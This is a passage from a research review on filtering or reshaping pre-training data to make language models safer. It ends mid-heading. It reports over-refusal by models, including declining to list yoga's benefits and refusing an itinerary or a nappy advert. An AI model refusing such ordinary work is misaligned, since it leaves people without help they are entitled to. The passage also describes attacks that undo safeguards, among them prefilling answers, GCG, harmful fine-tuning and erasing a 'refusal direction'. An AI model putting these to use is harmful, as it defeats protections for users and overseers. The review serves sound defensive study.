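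In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) labelled each token separately and tried two ways of handling the unwanted ones. In loss masking, the model reads these tokens as context but does not train on predicting them. Removal also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from reading the unwanted tokens.

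The researchers' models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical and other text.

In tests on models with 521 million parameters, the share of tokens filtered ranged from 3 to 50 percent. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. Both methods had a larger effect on bigger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

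Testing how well a model predicts text favours this method, because the filter directly stops the model from practising on the filtered text. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave the largest models medical exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of questions, and token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects.

After token filtering, answers to commonly searched health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct, according to a judging model. (This figure is from the paper's text; the figure in a chart caption is as little as a twentieth.) One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but false, which could itself be dangerous if a user believed them.

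Rathi and Radford's retraining results are less encouraging for document filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues. They compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to erase a subject from a trained model by scrambling its internal states. They measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model had to be retrained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Compared with RMU, token removal required 13 times as much text, loss masking three times as much, and document filtering only 1.5 times as much.

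The two studies used different subjects, comparison methods and measures of recovery, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, the tenfold advantage of document filtering may not hold in other settings. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to the computing power used to pre-train them. Filtering became less effective as model size increased, though more slowly than RMU did.

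A filtered model also needs to behave sensibly when someone raises the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

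Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to notice that the subject is unfamiliar. That would explain why filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. This kind of recognition may not work for toxic language, which consists mostly of common words. Some studies have also found that filtering toxic text can weaken safety. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies.

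### Classifier errors and dual-use science

The filters in these experiments make many mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web documents that their term search had flagged. By their reported counts, the model put only about 8,500 of them, or 11 percent, in the target category, but the strong filter removes all the rest as well.

The classifier reduces the loss of harmless documents but does not prevent it entirely. The weak filter removed, for example, a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Most of the material it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was probably harmless. The researchers did not measure its error rate on the training data because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

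Better classifiers could keep most of these pages in the training data. A version that used the classifier in both phases of training scored 25.7 percent on biology with hidden options, still close to guessing, and had a general average of 57.4 percent. Discarding every page that contains suspicious words therefore seems unnecessary.

Missed documents are a more serious problem than false alarms. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the cut-off to remove more text, but this made the models worse at everything else. They expect this loss to be smaller in larger models, which can learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But they warn that, for the same reason, a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter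 misses.

Even with a perfect classifier, developers would still have to decide what to do with dual-use science, which serves both medicine and weapons. The weak filter also removed a study of blood cells from people with hepatitis B, a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. A vaccine researcher would want a model trained on such texts. O'Brien and colleagues take WMDP-Bio as their target and do not try to draw the boundary between useful and dangerous science.

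One way around the problem is to give different users different access. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. They find that a developer could restore the missing knowledge without repeating all of pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a database of the missing material, where the model's ability to use supplied text becomes an advantage. Both arrangements require the developer to control access, so neither helps a vaccine researcher who wants to run an open-weight model independently.

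### What developers filter now

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta published in 2024 and 2025. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering harmful content said precisely what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

A more recent example is Beam, the first open-weight model from the developer Reflection. It has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Reflection's safety filters. The company removed duplicate passages, which reduces the risk that the model memorises them. It also removed or redacted personal data and filtered out content that is "not safe for work", a label usually applied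 to sexual or graphic material.

None of these filters targets knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Reflection says future filtering will include detection for specific harms. For now, Beam depends mainly on safety training. In the company's own conversation tests after that training, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

The case for filtering is strongest for models like Beam, which anyone can retrain. Beam scored 48.5 percent on a test of routine molecular biology, where 33 percent is already above the median for expert biologists. The test does not measure the ability to make a weapon. Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological-weapons risk as "Limited" because it sees no material increase in risk over comparable open models. By that standard, a developer has little reason to filter as long as its competitors don't.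 An attacker could also avoid a filtered model by downloading an unfiltered one of similar ability.

Developers may also have a commercial incentive not to filter harmful material. Science, technology and mathematics make up almost a quarter of Beam's pre-training text, and Reflection considers this material valuable enough to repeat it about twice on average. A filter for dual-use biology would remove some of the text that developers most want to keep.

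### Harm assembled from harmless parts

A model may be able to work out harmful content that its training data never contained. The clearest experiment on this used image generators, not language models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. Each version then produced 10,000 images, which an automated judge labelled.

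| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced the number of unsafe images without measurably reducing image quality. But even the model trained on no images labelled unsafe produced many unsafe ones, though nine tenths of the prompts were designed to elicit them. On the harmless prompts, about 1 percent of images were unsafe whatever the training data contained.

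To test whether unsafe pictures missed by the filter explained this, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four automated judges flagged, which was 14.7 percent of the collection. The rate fell only to 13.6 percent. Their training images came from other image generators, but a model trained on real photographs had a higher rate, 23.1 percent. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with a version adapted for safety lowered the rate to 9.6 percent.

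After testing these explanations, Friedrich and colleagues infer that the model combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that has seen people, kitchen knives and red paint might be able to draw a stabbing. The inference is reasonable, although they reach it mainly by ruling out alternatives.

The benefit of filtering was also easy to lose. When the researchers took the model trained without unsafe images and trained it further on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. By contrast, the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues remained effective after further training on harmless data.

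The difference may be that a violent picture only has to look violent, while a laboratory procedure fails if one important detail is wrong. The language models that scored at chance on WMDP-Bio with the options hidden evidently could not work out the missing biology from what they had left. But they were small and weak. A much larger model that reasons well might fill in those gaps, and neither filtering study tested one.

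Answering many harmful requests takes no rare knowledge. One example is the material on abusers' tactics that Claude Opus 5 supplied in Anthropic's child-safety test. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning this material would also leave the model unable to help parents and teachers.

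## The view that models must see harmful material to learn to resist it

A heavily filtered model may be less useful to parents and teachers, and some researchers think it may also be less safe. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and pre-training is where it learns most of what it can recognise. A homework assistant that had never read about cheating would struggle to tell a pupil who is revising from one who is copying, and a few hundred examples of refusals might not teach it the difference.

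Filtering pre-training data also can't keep harmful material away from a model permanently. Users will bring it into conversations, and a model may assemble harmful content from harmless parts, as image generators trained on filtered pictures seem to do. A model that learned nothing about harm in pre-training can rely only on its safety training, which covers few kinds of request. On this argument, removing harmful text makes that narrow coverage a bigger problem.

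Methods that developers apply after pre-training may also depend on early exposure, because many of them strengthen or suppress something already in the model. Li and colleagues suggest that if safety training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it, developers could give the model a clearer idea of toxicity from the start. They point out that people are often toxic by accident because they don't know the many ways a remark can be offensive.

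### Adding toxic text to the training data

A model has more concepts to represent than it has entries in its hidden state, so concepts have to share space. Li and colleagues measure how much a concept overlaps with others and call this its entanglement. If v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, then

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|.

The overlap between two directions is 0 when they are at right angles, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 1 when they lie along the same line. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the one for medical vocabulary, for example, a developer who suppresses toxicity will also damage the model's medical writing.

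The researchers first studied this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into a hidden state with four entries, so some overlap was unavoidable. With N patterns and M entries, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but as the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the others' level of about 0.8. They reasoned that toxicity might be similarly entangled in a model trained on filtered text, where it is rare.

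They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version saw the same amount of C4, the filtered web collection. To this they added enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

With 25 percent 4chan text, probes read toxicity from inside the model only about one percentage point more accurately on average than with none. Li and colleagues emphasise the attention heads (the separate units in each layer that carry out attention) where probes were most accurate. The model trained on 4chan had more heads from which a probe could read toxicity very accurately, and one of their methods for reducing toxic output adjusts only the best 30.

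This method, called steering, shifts the internal values of those heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The researchers also tried a polite instruction in the prompt, as well as supervised fine-tuning and a common form of preference training, both on general-purpose data. They had each model continue 3,000 openings from each of two test sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and scored the results with Perspective API. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 for the models trained with 0 and 10 percent 4chan text.

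| Treatment after pre-training | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
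| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model without treatment but less toxic after every treatment, by a large margin for steering and preference training. Under steering, the benefit peaked at 10 percent 4chan text and shrank at higher proportions.

The very low scores under strong steering are less impressive because strong steering also made the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its prediction loss, where lower is better, rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. The results under weak steering support this view better, because the 4chan model's ToxiGen score fell to 16.3 with a loss of only 2.65. Both figures are better than those of the model without 4chan under strong steering.

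Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of requests against the model trained without 4chan text and 82 percent against the model trained on data that was 10 percent 4chan text. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 and 38.5 percent, respectively. The gap between the two models under strong steering is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. This test is the study's only evidence on harmful requests as opposed to toxic language.

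Mendu and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of C4 pages are toxic, so the study doesn't test a model trained without any harmful text. Its results suggest that more exposure to such text can help, up to a point. They don't show whether the toxicity itself made the difference, because the 4chan posts are also informal and argumentative, and C4 contains less writing of that kind. Training another version on the same quantity of harmless forum chat would have answered this question.

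### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Models can be exposed to harmful topics without seeing raw abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful web pages while changing how it was presented. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and used automated classifiers to score web text for harm from 0 to 5.

A Llama model rewrote text scored 1 to 3, adding context and warnings. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the worst text, scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.

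They also put a warning marker at a random 5 percent of positions in unsafe text so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm. SafeBeam, a method for generating answers, uses this association without needing to show the user the marker. At each step it compares several possible continuations, discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

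All the models then had the same kind of safety training and rarely answered plainly worded harmful requests afterwards. To see how well this lasted, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them again. The attack success rate of the model with ordinary pre-training nearly quadrupled. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning. From the third row onwards, each row adds to the one before.

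| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning markers and SafeBeam added | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures it helped least of the three types of text they added. It lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewriting. They added the steps in a fixed order, so moral education may have had a smaller effect because earlier steps had already lowered the rate.

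The warning markers worked far better when the researchers included them in pre-training. With markers added only in later fine-tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30 percent.

The important comparison for the exposure argument is between the first two rows, where removing everything with a harm score above 0 made the model slightly more likely to give harmful help. But this filter removed mildly sensitive text as well as abuse, so the model lost much of the sober discussion from which it could have learned why something is harmful. A filter that removed only the worst pages might have done better. The comparison also concerns how well refusals survive further training, because all the models refused plain requests before that training.

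The other results in the table are evidence against the idea that models need to see harmful material in its original form. Every version trained with rewritten text did better than the one trained on raw web text. Explanations of harm and examples of refusing it seem to help more than the harmful pages themselves.

### When to introduce safety data

If models should learn about harm in context, developers still have to choose when in training to introduce it. A model might benefit from learning ordinary language first, as a child learns to read before learning about massacres. But what a model learns late in training may be easier to undo.

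Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared these possibilities using the data and model size of Maini and colleagues. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. One had the rewritten text and refusals from the start, two others had them only after training on safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, and the fourth trained on safe text throughout. The researchers tested each model after pre-training, after instruction and safety training, and after further training on GSM8K. They publish the attack success rates as charts, and the table gives the starting points that led to the lowest rates.

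| Test | Best start with ordinary generation | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Under the GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model that already has a stable grasp of language can absorb safety lessons more deeply. SafeBeam is different because it depends on an accurate link between the warning marker and harmful text, and a model trained with the marker from the start has more time to learn that link. Their probes support this explanation, since safe and harmful web text was easiest to separate inside models trained with the markers from the start. Without the markers, starting early improved the separation only slightly.

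The differences in timing need to be replicated before a developer relies on them. Sam and colleagues appear to measure variation by sampling each model's answers five times, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the models again. Introducing safety data later also means using less of it in total. They reply that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount alone cannot explain the differences.

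Immediately after pre-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. This is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because the other three were also trained on refusals and none of the four was trained on raw web text. The result shows that adding refusals and explanations to safe data improves safety, but not that filtering made the model less safe than leaving the harmful pages in would have.

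### Safety reflection during pre-training

*Beyond Safe Data*, by a separate group (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), left the text as it was and added judgements about it. The researchers split each document into segments of up to about 100 words. After each segment, a small safety classifier inserted a short note, called a safety reflection, that marked the segment as safe or unsafe and named the kind of harm if it was unsafe. An unsafe verdict comes with a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop when it detects that it has written something harmful.

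They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from an educational subset of FineWeb, one with reflections and one without. After pre-training and before any safety training, attacks that gave the model a harmful text to complete succeeded 9.89 percent of the time without reflections and 2.92 percent with them. The rate was 1.01 percent for a version whose reflections also hinted at what the next segment would cover. Maini and colleagues report 44 percent for an ordinary model at this stage and 11 percent for their own, but they used different training data, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

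The benefit disappeared when later training did not use the same format. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this with an attack in which the attacker writes the first few characters of the model's answer. The model gave harmful help in 64.2 percent of cases without any reflections and in 65.5 percent with reflections in pre-training alone. Reflections in later training alone reduced the figure to 17.7 percent, and adding them to pre-training as well reduced it to 7.5 percent.

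Training on reflections in both stages seems to have helped the model recognise harm as well as keep checking for it. When asked to classify responses, the model trained this way caught 91.2 percent of the unsafe ones, compared with 80.4 percent for the model that saw reflections only in later training. However, a smaller share of the responses it flagged were actually unsafe, at 94.9 percent compared with 97.8. In smaller models, placing reflections every 300 words instead of every 100 raised the success rate of the same attack from 21.2 to 39.4 percent.

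A reflection comes after the text it judges, so the model may write part of a harmful answer before it stops. The habit of reflecting is also easy to remove from an open-weight model. If the developer controls fine-tuning and mixes in a few reminders, attacks succeed 0 percent of the time after training on mathematics and 7 percent after training on harmful answers. Without that control, the rates are 20.8 and 79.5 percent.

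These experiments support the view that a model benefits when lessons about harm appear across a wide range of text. They do not support adding more harmful text, because both models were trained on the same educational web pages.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that learns about harm throughout pre-training might mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 harmless requests on controversial or dangerous-sounding subjects, and found that their model was no more likely to refuse than one with ordinary pre-training. In their introduction, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

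Li, Tang and colleagues found a clearer problem in SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. SafeLM was helpful on 88.7 percent of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.7 percent for a model with ordinary pre-training. SafeLM refused to write a Japan travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate, and it refused to help advertise nappies. It also scored half as well as the other model on a test of following precise instructions.

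SafeLM had different instruction training from the model it was compared with, so its pre-training may not be the cause of its refusals. Sam and colleagues provide a better test because they gave all their models the same later training. With ordinary generation, the models that met safety data early were slightly more willing to answer everyday requests. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more often, although a larger share of the answers they gave was helpful. The extra refusals may therefore come more from how SafeBeam uses the warning marker than from the rewritten text.

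The model with safety reflections was helpful on 96.0 percent of the everyday requests, and the version with hints on 92.7 percent. Neither rate differs from that of ordinary pre-training by more than chance could explain. But requests for itineraries and advertisements are an easy test. Overcaution about poisons or abuse would show up in answers to questions about those subjects, such as which garden plants are dangerous to dogs.

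### Missing knowledge and learned disposition

Removing text about dangerous biology left models without that knowledge even after considerable retraining, while removing toxic and generally harmful text sometimes left them easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the two kinds of filtering remove different things. A model can learn precise, specialised knowledge only from the few documents that contain it. A disposition, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from ordinary text. If they are right, a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, but it can avoid explaining how to make a weapon without having that knowledge.

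The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer biology questions correctly. Li, Tang and colleagues used a judging model instructed to count any sign of willingness to help, even a vague or partial one. A filtered model could look safe on the first measure and unsafe on the second if it willingly gave useless instructions. Such a model would be fairly safe when asked about pathogens but unsafe when asked to write abuse, which takes no expertise.

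The distinction fits an artificial world that Li, Tang and colleagues built to test filtering. They invented thousands of drugs and gave each a set of effects, some of them harmful. They treated it as acceptable to state that a drug causes a harmful effect, since a patient might need to know, but not to name a drug when asked how to cause such an effect. They trained small models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the text and taught them all to refuse the forbidden questions. An attack counted as successful only if the model named a correct drug. In the table, the first attack supplies the opening of the model's answer, and the second trains the model further on harmless data.

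| Training text | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about harmful effects removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Forbidden statements removed, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing only the forbidden statements did not work, because the remaining text implied them. A model that has read that a drug causes heart failure, and has learned from safe examples how to reverse such statements, can name a drug that causes heart failure. Removing the whole subject did work, which supports the claim that filtering can suppress knowledge, but only if the filter also removes the facts from which a model could infer the rest. O'Brien and colleagues may have done this by discarding every document that contained enough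 suspicious terms.

Rewriting did worse than removal in this world, but in Maini and colleagues' experiment, adding rewritten text did better than removal alone. The distinction between knowledge and disposition can explain the difference. Rewriting changes the attitude towards the facts but keeps the facts themselves, which is a mistake when success depends on naming the right drug. Maini and colleagues' models were small and had probably learned few dangerous details, so their scores depended more on their tendency to comply with harmful requests.

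Removing the whole subject lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent, while the model with reflections scored 75.0 percent. However, some of the permitted questions were about the harmful effects of drugs, which the heavily filtered model had no chance to learn, so part of the drop was due to the choice of questions.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Before any treatment, the model that Li and colleagues trained without 4chan was less toxic than the one trained with it, and Longpre and colleagues also found that removing toxic pages made output less toxic. If dispositions came from ordinary text alone, filtering would not have had this effect. Filtering weakens the disposition at first, but it also seems to remove some of the ability to recognise toxicity, which later training and steering can use. O'Brien and colleagues need this third element, recognition,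 to explain why a model that starts out less toxic can end up more toxic than another after the same treatment.

A model doesn't always need to have seen a kind of material in training to recognise it. Rathi and Radford's filtered model could still learn to refuse health questions, perhaps because the questions were unfamiliar. A cruel message to a former partner might not seem unfamiliar to a model in the same way.

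O'Brien and colleagues also retested models from Maini and colleagues and found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' explanation but is not an independent test of it, because similar results prompted the explanation.

### The missing test on ordinary-looking requests

Several of these studies changed the pre-training data but kept the model design and most later training the same. Li and colleagues varied the share of toxic text, Maini and colleagues varied how it was treated, and Sam and colleagues varied the timing. Li, Tang and colleagues also kept the design and most later training the same when they compared models with and without reflections, but not when they compared their model with SafeLM. O'Brien and colleagues varied the biology text but gave their models no ordinary chat training.

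However, these five studies test safety with toxic openings, plainly worded harmful requests, biology questions, deliberate attacks and further training. None of the results above compares filtered and unfiltered chat models on natural distribution shift, such as the ordinary-looking conversations that Ren and colleagues used. A model could resist an attacker who writes the start of its answer and still reveal harmful information in a friendly discussion of history.

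An experiment to test this view would train at least four versions of one model from scratch. The first would train on raw web text, and the second on the same text without its harmful pages. The third would have explanations of harm in place of those pages. The fourth would have extra harmless text instead, to check that any benefit of the explanations did not come simply from more or better writing. All four would then have identical safety training. The researchers would repeat each version several times, because chance can produce differences of a few points between training runs.

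The test questions should come from people or from a program without access to the models' responses, and they should include harmless questions on the same subjects to detect over-refusal. Only half of the harmful goals should require specialised facts. Judges would have to record separately whether the model tried to help and whether its help was correct.

The competing views predict different results. If the gap between pre-training and safety training causes the failures, as Ren and colleagues believe, removing harmful pages should make failures less common, because safety training then has less to cover. If models must see harmful material to learn to resist it, the filtered model should try to help with harmful requests more often than the unfiltered one, and the model with explanations should do so least often. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should reduce correct answers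 to the specialised questions but have little or no effect on the rest.

Model size would be the main difficulty. Li and colleagues trained each of their billion-parameter models in under 12 hours on 16 processors, so a small version of the experiment would be affordable. But models of that size may be too weak to follow a five-question conversation or to give harmful help worth measuring.

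## The view that models recognise harm they fail to refuse

A model could learn to recognise harm from ordinary pre-training and still help with harmful requests if recognising harm does not reliably lead it to refuse. In the geography example, the assistant might recognise that naming the river in Vienna gives away the answer to question four, but name it anyway because its habit is to withhold the answer only when asked bluntly.

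The strongest argument for this view is that a model may learn to judge harm mainly in pre-training but to refuse mainly in safety training, so refusal could fail on requests that the model judges correctly. That would fit the results for Claude Opus 5, which handled many more child-safety conversations well when it had a system prompt, without further safety training. If this view is right, developers mainly need to get the model to act on judgements it already makes.

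### The refusal direction

The evidence began with a study of refusal alone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers separately averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal when tested on other instructions.

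They tested the direction by erasing it and by adding it. In the earlier two-number example, the direction was (2, 0). Erasing it turns the hidden state (2.5, 4) into (0, 4), and adding it turns the harmless average, (1, 1), into the harmful average, (3, 1). In the actual models, erasing the direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

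A permanent version of the erasure raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.0 to 79.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a Llama 2 model of the same size, the rate rose from 0 to 22.6 percent with the default system prompt and was 79.9 percent without it. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the erasure seems to have affected little besides refusal.

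Later work qualifies the idea of a single direction. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, which leaves many refusals unexplained. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, apparently because they share a common core.

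It was also unclear what the direction represented. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect either refusal or harm. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger".

### Two token positions

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues studied requests where the two do not coincide. They read the model's hidden state at the last token of the request and at the last of the fixed tokens that chat software adds after it to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. At both positions, the model has already read the whole request.

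The researchers noticed that models refuse harmful instructions less often when the closing tokens are missing. The refusal rate fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent for Llama 3, from 98.0 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2 and from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama 2. Because the requests were the same, the researchers suspected that models largely determine whether to refuse while processing the closing tokens.

They then separately averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that a model refused and of harmless requests that it answered, and used the two averages as cluster centres. They assigned the model's mistakes, which were the informative cases, to whichever centre was closer.

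| Position | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Last closing token | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of requests it wrongly refuses or answers mostly group by the requests' harmfulness. By the last closing token, they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply, though in Llama 2 this appears only in the later layers.

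The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, and the harmless centre included other XSTest questions. Some of the refused requests' closeness to that centre at the end of the request could therefore reflect a shared style of question, but this cannot explain why the same requests are closer to the other centre a few tokens later.

### The harmfulness score

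Zhao and colleagues turned this comparison into a score for any request. At each layer, they take the cosine between the request's hidden state and the harmful centre, subtract the cosine with the harmless centre, and average the differences over all layers:

Δ_harm = (1/L) × Σ over layers l of [cos(h_l, μ_l,harmful) − cos(h_l, μ_l,harmless)].

Here L is the number of layers, h_l is the hidden state at the last token of the request, and the two μ terms are the centres. Take a model with three layers:

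| Layer | Cosine with harmful centre | Cosine with harmless centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

The average difference is 0.12, which is above zero, so the request counts as harmful. A matching refusal score is calculated at the last closing token, using the centres of refused and answered requests. If that score were −0.15, the model would represent the request as harmful at the end of its text but as acceptable just before the reply.

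In Llama 2, harmful requests that the model answered often had positive harmfulness scores, while harmless requests that it refused had clearly low ones. Across ordinary requests, harmfulness and refusal scores rose and fell together, which is why earlier studies could mistake one for the other.

Zhao and colleagues call the score the model's "belief" that a request is harmful, but it measures only how much closer the request's hidden state is to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. The result can depend on the measure of closeness. In the two-number example, the hidden state (2.5, 4) is nearer to the harmful average along the harmfulness direction, but its cosine similarity is 0.77 with the harmful average and 0.97 with the harmless one. The score above would therefore count the request as harmless. The cut-off of zero is also a convention, and the researchers say the best value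 may be different.

### Making a harmless request look harmful

The hidden states of harmful requests could cluster together without affecting the model's behaviour. To test whether the harmfulness direction has an effect, Zhao and colleagues added it to the hidden states of harmless requests. This made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of them, while adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

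Refusals alone cannot distinguish the two directions, because a model might refuse after judging a request harmful or because something pushed it towards words of refusal. The researchers therefore asked the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judged the request harmful would answer "Certainly", while one that was only pushed towards words of refusal would answer "No".

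Suppose a model is asked whether a request about switching off the lights in a room is harmful. It normally answers "No". Adding a direction that represents harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should leave it as "No", because that is the word closest to a refusal.

Qwen2's answers matched this prediction. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of its answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them unchanged. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results for Llama 3 were similar, although the researchers had to adapt the question because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

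The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect on the earlier tokens alone. This difference makes the two interventions harder to compare, though we would also expect the refusal direction to have almost no effect on the request itself if it does not represent harm.

A later test gave better causal evidence for a Qwen model than for a Llama model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33 percent of judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Steering initially changed 23 percent in a Llama 3.1 model, but the effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same strength.

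Models may also lack a single representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harmful request. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. When they tried to make hate, harassment and violence requests look harmless to the model, the matching direction worked on all of them, but the direction for political campaigning worked on only 32 percent. A model could therefore recognise one kind of harm well and another poorly, so the problem of coverage still applies, at least partly, to this view.

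### Latent Guard

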